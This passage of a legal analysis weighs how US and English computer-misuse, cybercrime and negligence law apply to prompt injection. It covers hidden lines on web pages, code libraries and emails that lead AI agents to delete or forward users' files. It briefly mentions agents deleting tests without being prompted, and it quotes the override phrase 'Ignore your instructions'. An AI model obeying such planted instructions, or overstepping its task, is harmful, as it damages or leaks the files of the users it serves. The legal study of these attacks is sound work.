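Albert and colleagues suggest courts may prefer the narrower reading because the First Amendment protects speech, and judges may be more sympathetic to a defendant who wrote English than to one who wrote code. They doubt a claim based on a prompt such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive a constitutional challenge. But they also cite an appeals court's view that instructions people follow mechanically may not be protected speech, and a court could say the same of instructions for an agent.

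The Act's requirement that damage be intentional removes much of the threat to free speech. Check Point Research printed the text it found in Skynet, and Batllet publicly discussed the jqwik line, but neither wanted to damage anyone's computer. A court could accept that an English sentence is a command without putting either of them at risk of liability.

In the jqwik and Amazon extension cases, a prosecutor might not need to argue that English text counts as a program. Link released a library that printed his line, and the intruder put code into an extension, so both transmitted a program in the ordinary sense.

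### Does posting a page cause a transmission?

The museum's author puts the line on a website without sending it to anyone in particular. The website's server sends the page when the agent requests it. Albert and colleagues see this as a reason to limit liability, because the innocent user is arguably the one who transmits the text.

However, (a)(5)(A) applies to anyone who "causes" a transmission, not only to someone who transmits personally. People put pages on the web so that servers will send them to visitors. The union in *Pulte* also relied partly on others to transmit. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2011) describes a post on the union's website that urged members to "fight back" by emailing particular executives. The members sent those emails themselves, but the court still let the claim against the union proceed.

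Courts have also treated indirect delivery as transmission. In a 2002 appeal that Berris cites, someone inserted code into a computer system, and the code later reached hand-held computers. An instruction that travels through an automatic software update takes a similar route.

The author must also cause the transmission *knowingly*. This requirement protects someone who unwittingly forwards an infected file, and it would protect a museum volunteer whose website an intruder had altered. The person who hid the line meets the requirement because they knew that visitors' computers would receive the page. A prosecutor would not have to show that the author knew which models those visitors used.

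### What *Van Buren* means for a chatbot's user

The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of unauthorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although he was allowed to use it only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it, and a bad motive does not make permitted access unauthorised. In a footnote, the Court left undecided whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether contracts and policies can too.

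Most of the debate about prompt injection and *Van Buren* concerns people who type into a chatbot. In the law review article *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) argues that prompt injection exceeds authorised access. On this view, a model's content restrictions act as a gate, and someone who bypasses them with a deceptive prompt reaches parts of the system that the developer had not opened to users.

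Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) supports this with a comparison to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form and the database carries them out. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal" because it violates shared expectations about how people may properly get information from a server. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's user may ask questions but may not trick the system into handing over what its developer has restricted.

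Kilovaty acknowledges a difficulty with this argument, which is that Kerr also distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and it is hard to say how strong a model's restrictions must be to count as a barrier. In the Gray Swan contest, Claude Opus 4.5 was much harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If strength were the test, the same attack might be a crime against one model and lawful against the other, although both developers had plainly forbidden it. It makes more sense to ask whether the restriction was clear. One federal court in Utah took a similar approach when it held that guessing the addresses of unprotected but obviously sensitive web pages could be unauthorised access.

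Albert and colleagues are less certain than Kilovaty. Someone with no right to use the chatbot clearly violates (a)(2) by extracting information from it. But most users have permission to type into the chatbot, so whether they violate (a)(2) depends on whether the model or its hidden instructions form a separate "area". Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that a person must enter such an area, and a chatbot's user may be more like a thief who stands outside a closed door and talks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an off-limits area is enough.

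### Does the museum's author access anything?

The museum's author raises a different access problem because they never type anything into the user's agent. The agent visits the author's page and then opens files its user has allowed it to open. Albert and colleagues conclude that the person doing the accessing is the user, who has no wrongful intent. Khanna (2026), in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, similarly concludes that the attack falls into a gap in the law, because the author passes through no gate and the agent has permission for every gate it passes through.

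The SQL comparison is also weaker here. In a typical SQL injection, the attacker sends the command to the victim's server, so it is clear who made contact. An author who emails a planted instruction to somebody's assistant is closer to that attacker. But in *Pulte*, the Sixth Circuit rejected the access claim because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to send it emails. Sending an email to an open inbox may therefore be authorised, although a company that accepts emails has not thereby agreed to let senders command its software.

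The problem Khanna identified is real, but it concerns who accessed the files, not whether the author was allowed to have them. The police officer in *Van Buren* had a valid login, but the museum's author has no right to see a stranger's files under any reading of that case. If the law treats the agent as the author's tool, the author is an ordinary outsider who has taken files that were off limits.

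Albert and colleagues consider a similar theory for attacks on a model's training data, with the innocent party as a "conduit". They call it novel and say a court might not accept it. However, federal criminal law already has a general rule for people who act through others. Under section 2(b) of Title 18, a person who wilfully causes an act is punishable as if they had committed it, provided it would have been a federal offence if they had "directly performed" it. Taking the files directly would have violated (a)(2), so under this rule the agent's permission to open them and its lack of criminal intent would matter much less.

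No court is known to have applied section 2(b) to an AI agent, and a judge might hesitate to be the first in a criminal case. The section also covers only people who act wilfully, which includes the thief but not a researcher who left the line up out of curiosity. It does not apply to civil claims, so a user who sued the author would still have to solve the access problem another way.

Khanna proposes that Congress extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's aims. This would close the gap, as long as Congress kept the intent requirement. Without it, the change could cover someone whose leftover to-do note accidentally misled an agent.

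### The agent's choice

Under (a)(5)(A), the damage must occur "as a result of" the transmission. Khanna questions whether it does when an agent's own decision comes between the transmission and the damage. Unlike a conventional program, an agent can weigh a planted line and refuse to follow it, as Claude Code did with the jqwik line.

*Pulte* suggests that this does not break the chain of causation. The union's members could have ignored its appeal, and many probably did. An author who relies on an agent's obedience has an even weaker argument that the obedience was an independent event. The decision is only a modest precedent, though, because the court had to assume that Pulte's allegations were true, and some of the calls came from a dialling service that the union had allegedly hired.

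In an older case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a worm in 1988 that copied itself across university, government and military computers. Morris had not chosen each machine, and the worm spread much faster than he had expected. Under the version of the Act then in force, prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. The case is therefore useful on causation but much less useful on the intent to cause damage that (a)(5)(A) now requires.

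Causation may be harder to prove when an agent sometimes does the same harm unprompted. Albert and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to separate the effect of an injection from behaviour the system developed by itself. Suppose an agent deletes useful tests in 1% of ordinary runs and in 3% of runs where it has read a planted line. If the line never prevents a deletion, it caused about two-thirds of the deletions in the runs where the agent read it. That might be enough in a civil case, where a claimant need only show that the line was more likely than not the cause. It would not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the line caused a particular deletion, and a prosecutor would need the agent's logs to show what it was responding to.

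### Must the author have a particular computer in mind?

In *Pulte*, the Sixth Circuit described the required intent as a "conscious purpose" of causing damage to the company's computer system. A defendant might argue that an author who does not know which agents will read a page cannot intend to damage any of them. But the union had only one target, so the court had no reason to decide whether someone can intend to damage an unknown target.

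The wording of the Act favours the prosecution. The damage must be to "a protected computer", but the author need not be able to name that computer. A first offence under (a)(5)(A) carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, including damage to ten or more computers within a year, so Congress evidently expected some offenders to have many victims. Prosecutors have also used (a)(5) against people who created and sold malware, even though they could not have known every computer it would reach.

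An author who writes a line intending to delete the files of anyone whose agent obeys it therefore probably has the required intent. This would be true even if the line worked on Gemini and failed on Claude, or if the author had never heard of either model.

The Act has no offence of recklessly causing damage by a transmission. Subsection (a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. A researcher who leaves a destructive line on a public page, hoping no agent will obey it, is therefore probably outside (a)(5).

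This could matter a lot for Link, who on the known facts looks more clearly reckless than purposeful. If a jury believed that he meant the line as an insult and only risked that a model would obey it, the jury should acquit him under (a)(5)(A), however careless he was.

The Amazon intruder is in a worse position, even though the planted code never ran. Using Amazon's access token to change its repository looks like intentional access to a computer without authorisation. The change arguably impaired the integrity of Amazon's source code, and the company must have spent money investigating and replacing it. If so, (a)(5)(C) could apply whether or not the intruder wanted any customer to lose files. The claim that the text was deliberately broken would be no defence, though it might reduce the sentence. The intruder's claim that Amazon had handed over the access would be a better argument.

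### When no agent obeys

The author of a line that orders agents to delete files may be guilty of attempting an (a)(5)(A) offence even if every agent ignores it. The prosecution would have to prove that the author wanted the damage, and posting the line would probably be a substantial step. It would rarely help the author that the agents were too cautious to obey, since American law rarely excuses an attempt because it could not have succeeded.

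Sentencing is less straightforward. For an attempt, the ten-year maximum applies if the offence "would, if completed, have caused" one of the listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 or damage to ten computers. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. But when anyone's agent might read a line, it is unclear what completing the offence would mean, because the line could have worked on one agent or on a thousand. A court would probably have to consider what the author was trying to achieve, so evidence of expected traffic or earlier tests could affect the sentence as well as the verdict.

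The dispute about access also applies to attempted theft. If an author does not access a computer by making an agent forward files, then trying to make the agent forward them is not an attempt to violate (a)(2).

### Lawsuits and prosecutions so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no prosecution or civil ruling under the Act over a planted instruction. The evidence is mostly law firms' surveys, the latest from September, so a newer or sealed case is possible. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reported in August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. In *Elliott*, the judge relied on the court's own rules and powers to sanction prompt injection aimed at the court. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind in America.

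The closest civil case concerns direct prompt injection. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for medical information, sued its competitor Doximity for allegedly typing in prompts designed to extract the tool's hidden instructions. Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* reports that OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claim and based its case on unauthorised access and business torts instead. The case is on hold while the companies try mediation. Any ruling would mainly help with disputes about chatbot users, since Doximity allegedly typed the prompts itself.

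The Act also makes it hard for the museum's visitors to sue. A private claimant usually needs at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and only the government can count losses from related conduct that affected other people's computers. Private claimants also can't base a suit on damage to ten computers. An author whose line cost each of 200 strangers $50 could therefore face a serious criminal charge, even though any one victim's lawsuit under the Act would probably fail.

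### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 4, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the Act, among other laws, when somebody "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this task is ongoing and has no deadline.

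The Order may make a prosecution more likely but not easier to win, because an executive order cannot change the elements of a crime, and the word "illegally" does not resolve the existing disputes about access and damage. Whether the museum's author "utilizes AI" is also slightly unclear. The author runs no AI system but does exploit other people's, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that this is enough.

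The Order changes what prosecutors work on, but it expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so it gives private claimants nothing new. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they warn companies that test or deploy agents with weakened safeguards of legal risks "that did not exist just a few months ago".

The Order also lists the federal wire fraud law, which may suit some thefts better than the Act. Wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud but, as Berris explains, no unauthorised access to a computer. A prosecutor could use it against someone who hid text on a website to make agents send cryptocurrency, without having to establish who accessed what. The prosecutor would still have to show that the author meant to obtain money or property by deception, and the defence might argue that only the agent was deceived and that an agent owns nothing. The prosecutor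 would probably reply that the money belonged to the agent's user, whom the author set out to cheat.

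## English offences that need no particular target

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* could cover a researcher who leaves a destructive line on a public page and hopes no agent will obey it. The offence applies to people who were reckless about interfering with a computer as well as to people who meant to, and they need not have had any particular computer in mind. The Act does not mention AI agents, so lawyers would have to apply its general wording, with help from a few cases about emails and databases.

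### What section 3 requires

A person commits the offence if they do an act "in relation to a computer" that they know is unauthorised, and either intend it to interfere or are reckless about whether it will. The interference can be with how a computer or program operates, access to a program or data, or the reliability of data. Temporary interference is enough. The maximum sentence is ten years.

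Prosecutors must prove that the person intended interference or was reckless about it, but not that any interference happened. So when a text has failed, they can sometimes charge the full offence rather than an attempt under the Criminal Attempts Act, which would require intent.

Under section 3(4), the intention or recklessness "need not relate to" any particular computer, any particular program or data, or any particular kind of program or data. American prosecutors have to infer a similar rule from the phrase "a protected computer". In England, an author who wants to wreck the files of anyone whose agent obeys the text cannot defend themselves by saying they had never heard of the model that obeyed it.

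Section 3(4) widens what the author's state of mind can be about, but the author must still have that state of mind. The joker, who foresaw no risk, is therefore not reckless. The author must also still have known that the act was unauthorised.

### Finding the unauthorised act

The requirement that the act be unauthorised causes more difficulty for a web page than the choice of model does. Under section 17(8), an act is unauthorised if the person doing it has neither the right to decide whether it may be done on that computer nor the consent of someone who has that right. The museum's author is entitled to post pages on the museum's website, so the posting itself is authorised.

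If an agent follows an instruction in the text to delete files, the deletion is an act in relation to the user's computer. The Act treats causing an act as doing it, and the user never agreed to let the author delete anything. The user gave the agent permission to delete files for the user's own purposes, so that permission doesn't help the author.

If every agent ignores the line, the prosecution needs some other unauthorised act. The best candidate is the arrival of the hidden text on a visitor's computer. But the visitor's agent requested the page, so the author can argue that the visitor consented to receiving it.

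David Lennon made a similar argument about emails. He was 16 when the insurance company Domestic & General dismissed him. In early 2004 he used a program to send the company either half a million or five million emails (the judgment contains both figures), most of them apparently from its human resources manager. His lawyer argued that the company had set up its servers to receive emails and had therefore consented to every one. A district judge dismissed the charge, but in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) the High Court held that there was a case to answer.

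Mr Justice Jack accepted that people who can receive emails ordinarily consent to receiving them, much as householders consent to visitors coming to the front door. But a householder does not consent to burglars, or to a letter box "choked with rubbish". The company's consent did not cover emails meant to interrupt its system instead of communicating with it. The judge suggested deciding whether Lennon knew that by considering what answer he would have expected if he had asked the company first. According to The Register's *Teen hacked e-mail server* (2006), Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew.

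Anyone who plants a destructive line would struggle to pass the same test. An author who asked visitors for permission to tell their agents to delete the visitors' files would expect them to refuse. The researcher would also expect a refusal, even after assuring visitors that the agents would probably not obey. *Lennon* also makes the sender's purpose relevant to consent, whereas in *Van Buren* a bad motive did not make permitted access unauthorised.

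The case has limits as a precedent. Lennon's emails did harm through their number, and the other judge, Lord Justice Keene, distinguished emails that overwhelm a server from those a recipient "merely does not want". A single hidden sentence would not overwhelm a server, so the prosecution would have to rely on Jack's reasoning about purpose, which applies more easily to the thief than to the curious researcher. Jack also thought that an email with a false sender's name might fall within the owner's consent if somebody sent it as a joke.

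A court might also hesitate to find a crime every time an agent downloads a page and nothing happens. The researcher whose line failed therefore has a reasonable defence, but would be in a much weaker legal position if one agent had followed it.

### The protest, the intruder and more serious damage

Section 3 would suit a case like jqwik's better than the American Act does. Suppose a maintainer in England released the same line, realising that an agent might delete users' tests, and an agent did. The maintainer could be guilty even without wanting the tests deleted. Users who install a testing library agree to let it run their tests, but not to lose them. The maintainer's best argument would be that users consented to the risk if they had read a full warning and continued to run the library with an agent.

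In the Amazon case, the unauthorised act is clearly the intruder's change to Amazon's repository. The altered computer need not be the one the person hoped to impair, so an intruder who wanted the code to damage customers' computers would have committed the full offence even though a syntax error kept it from running. If the intruder had broken the code on purpose, being reckless about whether somebody would repair it could still be enough for the offence.

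Success rates matter more for section 3ZA, which covers serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security. The act must cause such damage or create "a significant risk" of it. A line that could disrupt a hospital only through one obsolete model might not create a significant risk, even if its author wanted to cause the damage. The author would then avoid section 3ZA's maximum sentence of 14 years or life, but could still face a charge under section 3.

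Section 3 has changed since Lennon's case, when it required an unauthorised modification of a computer's contents. A broader version replaced it in England in October 2008. In the Act as it stood in August 2026, the latest amendments to these offences date from 2023 and affect only sentencing in magistrates' courts. There is no specific defence for security research.

### Files that an agent copies

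The museum's original hidden line told agents to send files, not delete them. Copying a file may not affect how the computer works, so section 1 of the Act is a more natural charge. It applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Copying or moving the data counts as access. The offender need not have any particular data or computer in mind. The maximum sentence is two years.

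This definition avoids much of the American dispute about whether the author or the user's agent accessed the files, because an author who makes the agent copy them has arguably caused a computer to perform a function. But *DPP v Bignell*, a case described in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, could help the defence. Two police officers asked an operator to look up information on the police national computer. The operator didn't know they wanted it for private purposes. The court held that the officers had not committed the section 1 offence. The House of Lords later explained that, on one view of the facts, they had merely asked the operator to obtain the information, and he had not exceeded his authority.

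The museum's author could likewise claim to have only asked an agent that was allowed to open the files. But the comparison is weak, because the operator was a person who could answer proper requests from police officers. The agent is software, and its user had never authorised it to answer requests from strangers. A court that treated the agent like the operator would create the same gap in English law that Khanna identified in American law.

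### Making and supplying the text

Someone can also commit an offence before any agent reads the text. Section 3A covers a person who makes, adapts or supplies an "article" intending someone to use it to commit one of the offences above, or who supplies one believing that such use is likely. Downloading a published attack in order to use it is also an offence. "Article" includes any data held in electronic form, so a planted instruction qualifies whether or not it counts as malware.

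The number of models a line works on makes no difference to intended use, since a thief who writes a line for one rare model still intends a crime. The number does matter for likely use, which depends on what other people will do with the text. A line that works on few models is less attractive to criminals, so its supplier has some reason to think that nobody will use it. That reason is much weaker if one of those models is extremely popular.

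The likelihood concerns a text's use in attacks, which can be very likely even if the text is very unlikely to work in any one of them. A supplier who knew that criminals were already collecting such texts could not rely on a 1% success rate to show that criminal use was improbable.

The Act does not define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the article can do and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sharing it with a vetted list of security professionals helps the supplier's case more than posting it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether the article has widespread legitimate uses. The supplier must actually believe that criminal use is likely, and suspicion is not enough.

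Dziemian and colleagues gave their full set of attacks to government institutes, which are close to the guidance's vetted list. They limited the open release to 95 texts, which reduced both the number of potential victims and the texts' appeal to criminals.

A large release could still raise a problem of counting, because a prosecutor might describe a file of 95 texts as one article, while its supplier would describe it as 95. If each text had an independent 2% chance of criminal use (an invented figure), the chance that somebody would misuse at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁹⁵, or about 85%. The supplier could then believe that misuse of the collection was likely but that misuse of any particular text was not.

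### "Designed or adapted primarily"

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has a narrower test. Article 6 requires member countries to outlaw making or distributing a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for committing specified computer crimes. The maker or distributor must also intend somebody to use it for such a crime. The article exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

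A text can meet this test even if it rarely works, because people can design something for a crime and design it badly. Wording tuned to a single model may even be better evidence of design than a general instruction that happens to work on several.

It is less clear that a sentence is a "device" or a "program". The Convention's definition of computer data, which the Crown Prosecution Service quotes, includes a program "suitable to cause a computer system to perform a function". If the same idea of a program applies to Article 6, one system that reliably follows the text should be enough, because the definition refers to "a computer system", not most systems. A text that no known system follows would be harder to fit within that definition. English prosecutors do not need to show that a sentence is a program, because section 3A also covers data.

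A design test also works badly for dual-use instructions. For example, an IT department and a thief could write the backup line from Skill-Inject in identical words. The table shows how the three tests would probably apply.

| Text | Section 3A: intended criminal use | Section 3A: belief in likely criminal use | Article 6: designed primarily for crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's line that works on one rare model | Met | Met only if the thief supplies it and expects criminal use | Met if the text counts as a device |
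| Attack text that a researcher publishes as a warning | Not met | Depends on what the researcher believes readers will do | Design may be met, but not intended criminal use |
| IT department's backup line | Not met | Not met unless the department expects misuse | Not met |
| The same line, written by a thief | Met | Met only if the thief supplies it and expects criminal use | Doubtful from the wording alone |

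### Flashing images and readers with epilepsy

English law already has an offence for messages that can seriously injure some readers but leave most unharmed. Flashing images can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that trolls sent such images to the Epilepsy Society's profile while Zach, an eight-year-old with epilepsy, was raising money for it. Zach was unharmed, but other people reported seizures. The campaign that followed led to the offence in section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 31 January 2024.

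The offence covers someone who electronically sends or publishes flashing images without a reasonable excuse, if either of two conditions applies. One is that it is reasonably foreseeable that somebody with epilepsy would be among the viewers, and the sender intends such a person to suffer harm. The sender need not know who that person is, so this condition can apply to an audience of strangers.

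The other condition applies when the sender targets a particular person. The sender must know or suspect that this person has epilepsy, believe that they will or might see the images, and intend to harm them. The test is what the sender believed about the viewer, rather than what was reasonably foreseeable. Because the sender must intend the harm, merely suspecting that the images might hurt the person is not enough.

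Neither condition requires anyone to have a seizure. Harm includes alarm and distress, and the intended victim's epilepsy need not be photosensitive, so a sender can be guilty even if the images could never have caused that person a seizure. The maximum sentence is five years.

A thief who hides a line on a busy page, like someone who posts flashing images on a charity's profile, wants to harm whoever is susceptible and can expect many readers to be unaffected. The curious researcher would not be guilty under a rule modelled on section 183, because recklessness would not be enough.

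### The case of John Rivello

An American case that predates the British offence shows how a sender's knowledge of one reader can serve as evidence. In December 2016, the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written publicly about his epilepsy, received a flashing image on Twitter with the message that he deserved a seizure for his posts. He said he had an eight-minute seizure. Prosecutors traced the account to John Rivello, a Maryland man. According to Gizmodo, private messages from the account allegedly included "I know he has epilepsy" and "let's see if he dies".

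Texas charged Rivello with aggravated assault. The indictment, quoted in HuffPost's *Maryland Man Charged After Tweet Triggers Reporter's Seizure*, alleged that he acted "knowing that the complainant was susceptible to seizures". Federal prosecutors also charged him with cyberstalking, but ABA Journal's *Federal prosecutors drop charges against man accused of causing a journalist's seizure* reports that they dropped the charge. His lawyer had argued that the federal law required a pattern of messages. Raw Story reported in December 2019 that he was expected to plead guilty to a different state charge, but the outcome of the Texas case is unclear.

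In *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018), a federal judge in Maryland let Eichenwald's battery claim continue. According to the decision, as quoted by FindLaw, the image "would have the same impact on any person with plaintiff's condition". Mealey's (2020) reports that Rivello agreed to pay $100,000 and that the court entered final judgment on 10 September 2020. Because Rivello's offer ended the case, no jury in it decided what he had intended.

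### How far the comparison holds

A person who sends flashing images to someone with epilepsy can intend harm even though most people could watch them safely. Likewise, a person who plants an instruction can intend harm even if only some agents obey it.

The comparison is weaker when the author doesn't know whether any susceptible reader exists. Doctors can diagnose epilepsy before anyone sends an image, and Rivello allegedly knew that Eichenwald had it. There is no equivalent way to diagnose whether an agent will obey an untested line. The author may know that some agents obey some lines, but most attempts in the Gray Swan contest failed, so there may well be no agent that will obey this one.

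That author is more like someone who sends a pattern that has never caused a seizure, hoping that it will. The hope is still evidence of purpose. But section 183 defines flashing images as ones that carry a risk of a seizure for somebody with photosensitive epilepsy, so a completely harmless pattern would not qualify, whatever the sender wanted. An offence for planted text modelled on section 183 would need evidence that at least one real agent might obey the text. A successful test by the author would provide that evidence and make the author's knowledge much more like Rivello's.

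The victims also differ. A reader with epilepsy is the person who gets hurt, and cannot switch the condition off. When an agent obeys a planted instruction, the reader is a tool and its user bears the loss. The deployer could have chosen a more resistant model, blocked it from sending files or required approval for each transfer. It seems fair to expect more precautions from a company that runs software than from a child who opens a charity's page.

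Those missed precautions bear much more on who should pay for the loss than on what the author intended. Domestic & General could have restricted the emails its servers accepted, but Keene held that leaving a server open does not imply consent to an overwhelming flood of email. Similarly, a deployer that leaves an agent easy to manipulate has not consented to strangers manipulating it, though the deployer may still owe something to the users whose files it failed to protect.

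## Negligence: the FTC's case against Guess and its use for AI agents

When a firm's AI agent forwards a customer's files to a stranger, the firm rarely intended the disclosure, so the customer would normally sue for negligence. Courts have said little about how much care a firm that deploys an agent must take. Khanna looks for guidance in the FTC's 2003 case against Guess, which concerned the clothing company's website.

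### The case against Guess

Guess began selling clothes online in 1998. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, the site had been vulnerable to SQL injection and other well-known attacks since at least October 2000. In February 2002 a visitor used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers. Netcraft's *US regulators probe security lapses at retailers* credits the programmer Jeremiah Jacks with discovering the weakness.

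The danger was already known. DFRLab's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council think tank, quotes the FTC's complaint, which said that experts had warned about such attacks since at least 1997 and that reports of successful ones began in 2000. Guess had also told customers that it kept their personal information in an "unreadable, encrypted format at all times", which the FTC said was untrue.

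Guess settled in June 2003. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2003) required it to stop misrepresenting its security and to run a written security programme "reasonably designed" to protect customers' information. An outside expert had to assess the programme within a year and every two years after that. The order lasted 20 years, and none of its terms compensated customers.

The FTC accused Guess of deception, so the case did not establish a general duty to defend against SQL injection. The FTC can act against practices that are deceptive, meaning that they mislead consumers, or unfair, meaning roughly that they cause serious harm which consumers can't avoid and which no benefit outweighs. A shop that had the same flaw but had made no promises about security would have been harder to charge with deception. DFRLab found that the FTC's first cybersecurity cases all concerned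 deception and that unfairness cases followed a few years later.

Guess also admitted no violation, and the agreement waived any findings of fact or law. The FTC's *Start with security* warns that no court has made findings in settlements of this kind and that the orders bind only the companies concerned. The case is good evidence of what one regulator considered careless in 2003, but no judge has to follow it.

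### Khanna's proposal

Khanna says the settlement gave developers the duty to defend against SQL injection, which overstates what it did. The proposal is reasonable even without that support. Khanna wants the law to require deployers to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection and to pay for losses when they don't. Agents that can change files or run commands would face closer oversight, especially in high-risk industries.

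Both dangers are well known, and the company running the system can do much more about them than its customers can. But Guess could have fixed its problem cheaply and completely. In a similar case against the pet shop chain Petco, the FTC complained that the company had not used "simple, readily available defenses". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, argues that even a 99% effective defence against SQL injection would leave no database safe.

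Planted instructions have no complete fix, so a deployer's duty can't simply be to prevent them from working. David C recommends restricting the agent's tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. A deployer can always decide not to use one, though that may mean giving up a useful service.

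### The steps of a negligence claim

Suppose an accountancy firm uses an agent that can browse the web and open clients' records. The agent reads the museum page, follows its hidden line and sends a client's tax return to a thief. To win a negligence claim against the firm, the client would have to establish a duty, a breach, factual causation and a foreseeable kind of harm. The client would also have to address the thief's intervention.

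The firm probably owes its client a *duty* of care, because it agreed to look after the records. A stranger whose details were in the tax return would find it harder to establish a duty, since courts often recognise none to avoid purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should widen the duty to cover such harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Sending a client's tax return to a thief is a plausible example.

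*Breach* means failing to take reasonable care. A commentary hosted by OWASP, a software security non-profit, illustrates the difficulty of judging this with the example of RockYou, which suffered an SQL injection attack. The commentator thought most people would agree that RockYou had a duty to protect its users' information, but asked whether it would be in breach if it had written 4,999 database queries safely and made a mistake in one. A firm that had restricted all but one of its AI agent's tools might ask for similar leniency.

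To prove *factual causation*, the client must show that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. If the firm should have required an employee to approve each transfer, the client must show that the employee would have stopped this one. An employee who approved 200 transfers a day without reading them might not have.

The *kind of harm* is easy to establish here, since the theft of confidential records is the risk that makes it dangerous to give an agent both the records and access to the open web.

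The firm's last argument would be that the thief's *intervening act* caused the loss. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but usually not when the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant's conduct was careless. The American Law Institute adopted this rule in section 449 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law. The firm needed safeguards because thieves plant instructions, so it can't escape liability by showing that a thief planted one. It would have a better argument if the thief had bribed an employee to switch the safeguards off.

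### The same line and two deployers

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for breach. It compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the test compares B with the resulting reduction in P × L.

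Suppose that two accountancy firms' agents each read the museum page 100 times a year, and that each theft costs a client $40,000. All the figures here are invented. Firm A's model follows the hidden line once in 1,000 readings and Firm B's once in 20. Each firm could block transfers to unfamiliar addresses for $2,000 a year, which would stop 80% of thefts. It could also pay an employee $30,000 a year to approve every transfer, which would stop 90% of the thefts that the block missed.

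| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected thefts a year without precautions | 0.1 | 5 |
| Expected loss a year without precautions | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss prevented by the block (cost $2,000) | $3,200 | $160,000 |
| Further loss prevented by approval (cost $30,000) | $720 | $36,000 |
| Precautions worth their cost | Block only | Block and approval |

Leaving out human approval is negligent for Firm B but not for Firm A, although both agents read the same words. The difference depends on the stakes as well as the model. If each theft cost more than about $1.7 million, Firm A would need human approval too.

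Firm B also chose its model. With the block in place, switching to Firm A's model would prevent a further $39,200 of losses. If the switch cost $25,000 a year, it would be worth making, and human approval would then no longer be worth paying for. Using a susceptible model is therefore not careless in itself, but a firm that does so may need to spend more on other safeguards.

A real court would struggle to estimate P because success rates vary so much. Firm B might say it did not know its agent was so easy to manipulate, but it could have tested the agent. DFRLab found eleven complaints in which the FTC criticised companies for not testing or auditing their security.

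The formula counts much more strongly against the person who plants the line. Leaving it off the page is no burden, so even a small risk to strangers' files is hard to justify.

### OpenAI's statement and an unsolved problem

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The company described a test in which a planted email made its browser agent send the user's boss a resignation letter, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

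This is strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable from then on, especially to OpenAI and to businesses using its agents. Even a small firm that never read the statement could be negligent, particularly because David C's similar warning had appeared two weeks earlier.

A deployer that took reasonable care isn't negligent, even if the danger was foreseeable. OpenAI recommended precautions such as keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, checking its actions before confirming them, and giving it narrow tasks. A deployer would be hard to defend if it ignored all of these and told an agent with full access to a mailbox to take whatever action was needed.

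A deployer might reply that if even OpenAI can't solve the problem, a court can't say what a reasonable company would have done. Bush and Gray acknowledge that courts and regulators are still defining the standard of care. The FTC has also changed its mind about ordinary security. DFRLab reports that the FTC criticised companies in four complaints between 2008 and 2011 for not requiring regular password changes, but by 2016 was advising organisations to reconsider that practice. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that the FTC's data security order against the company LabMD was too vague to enforce.

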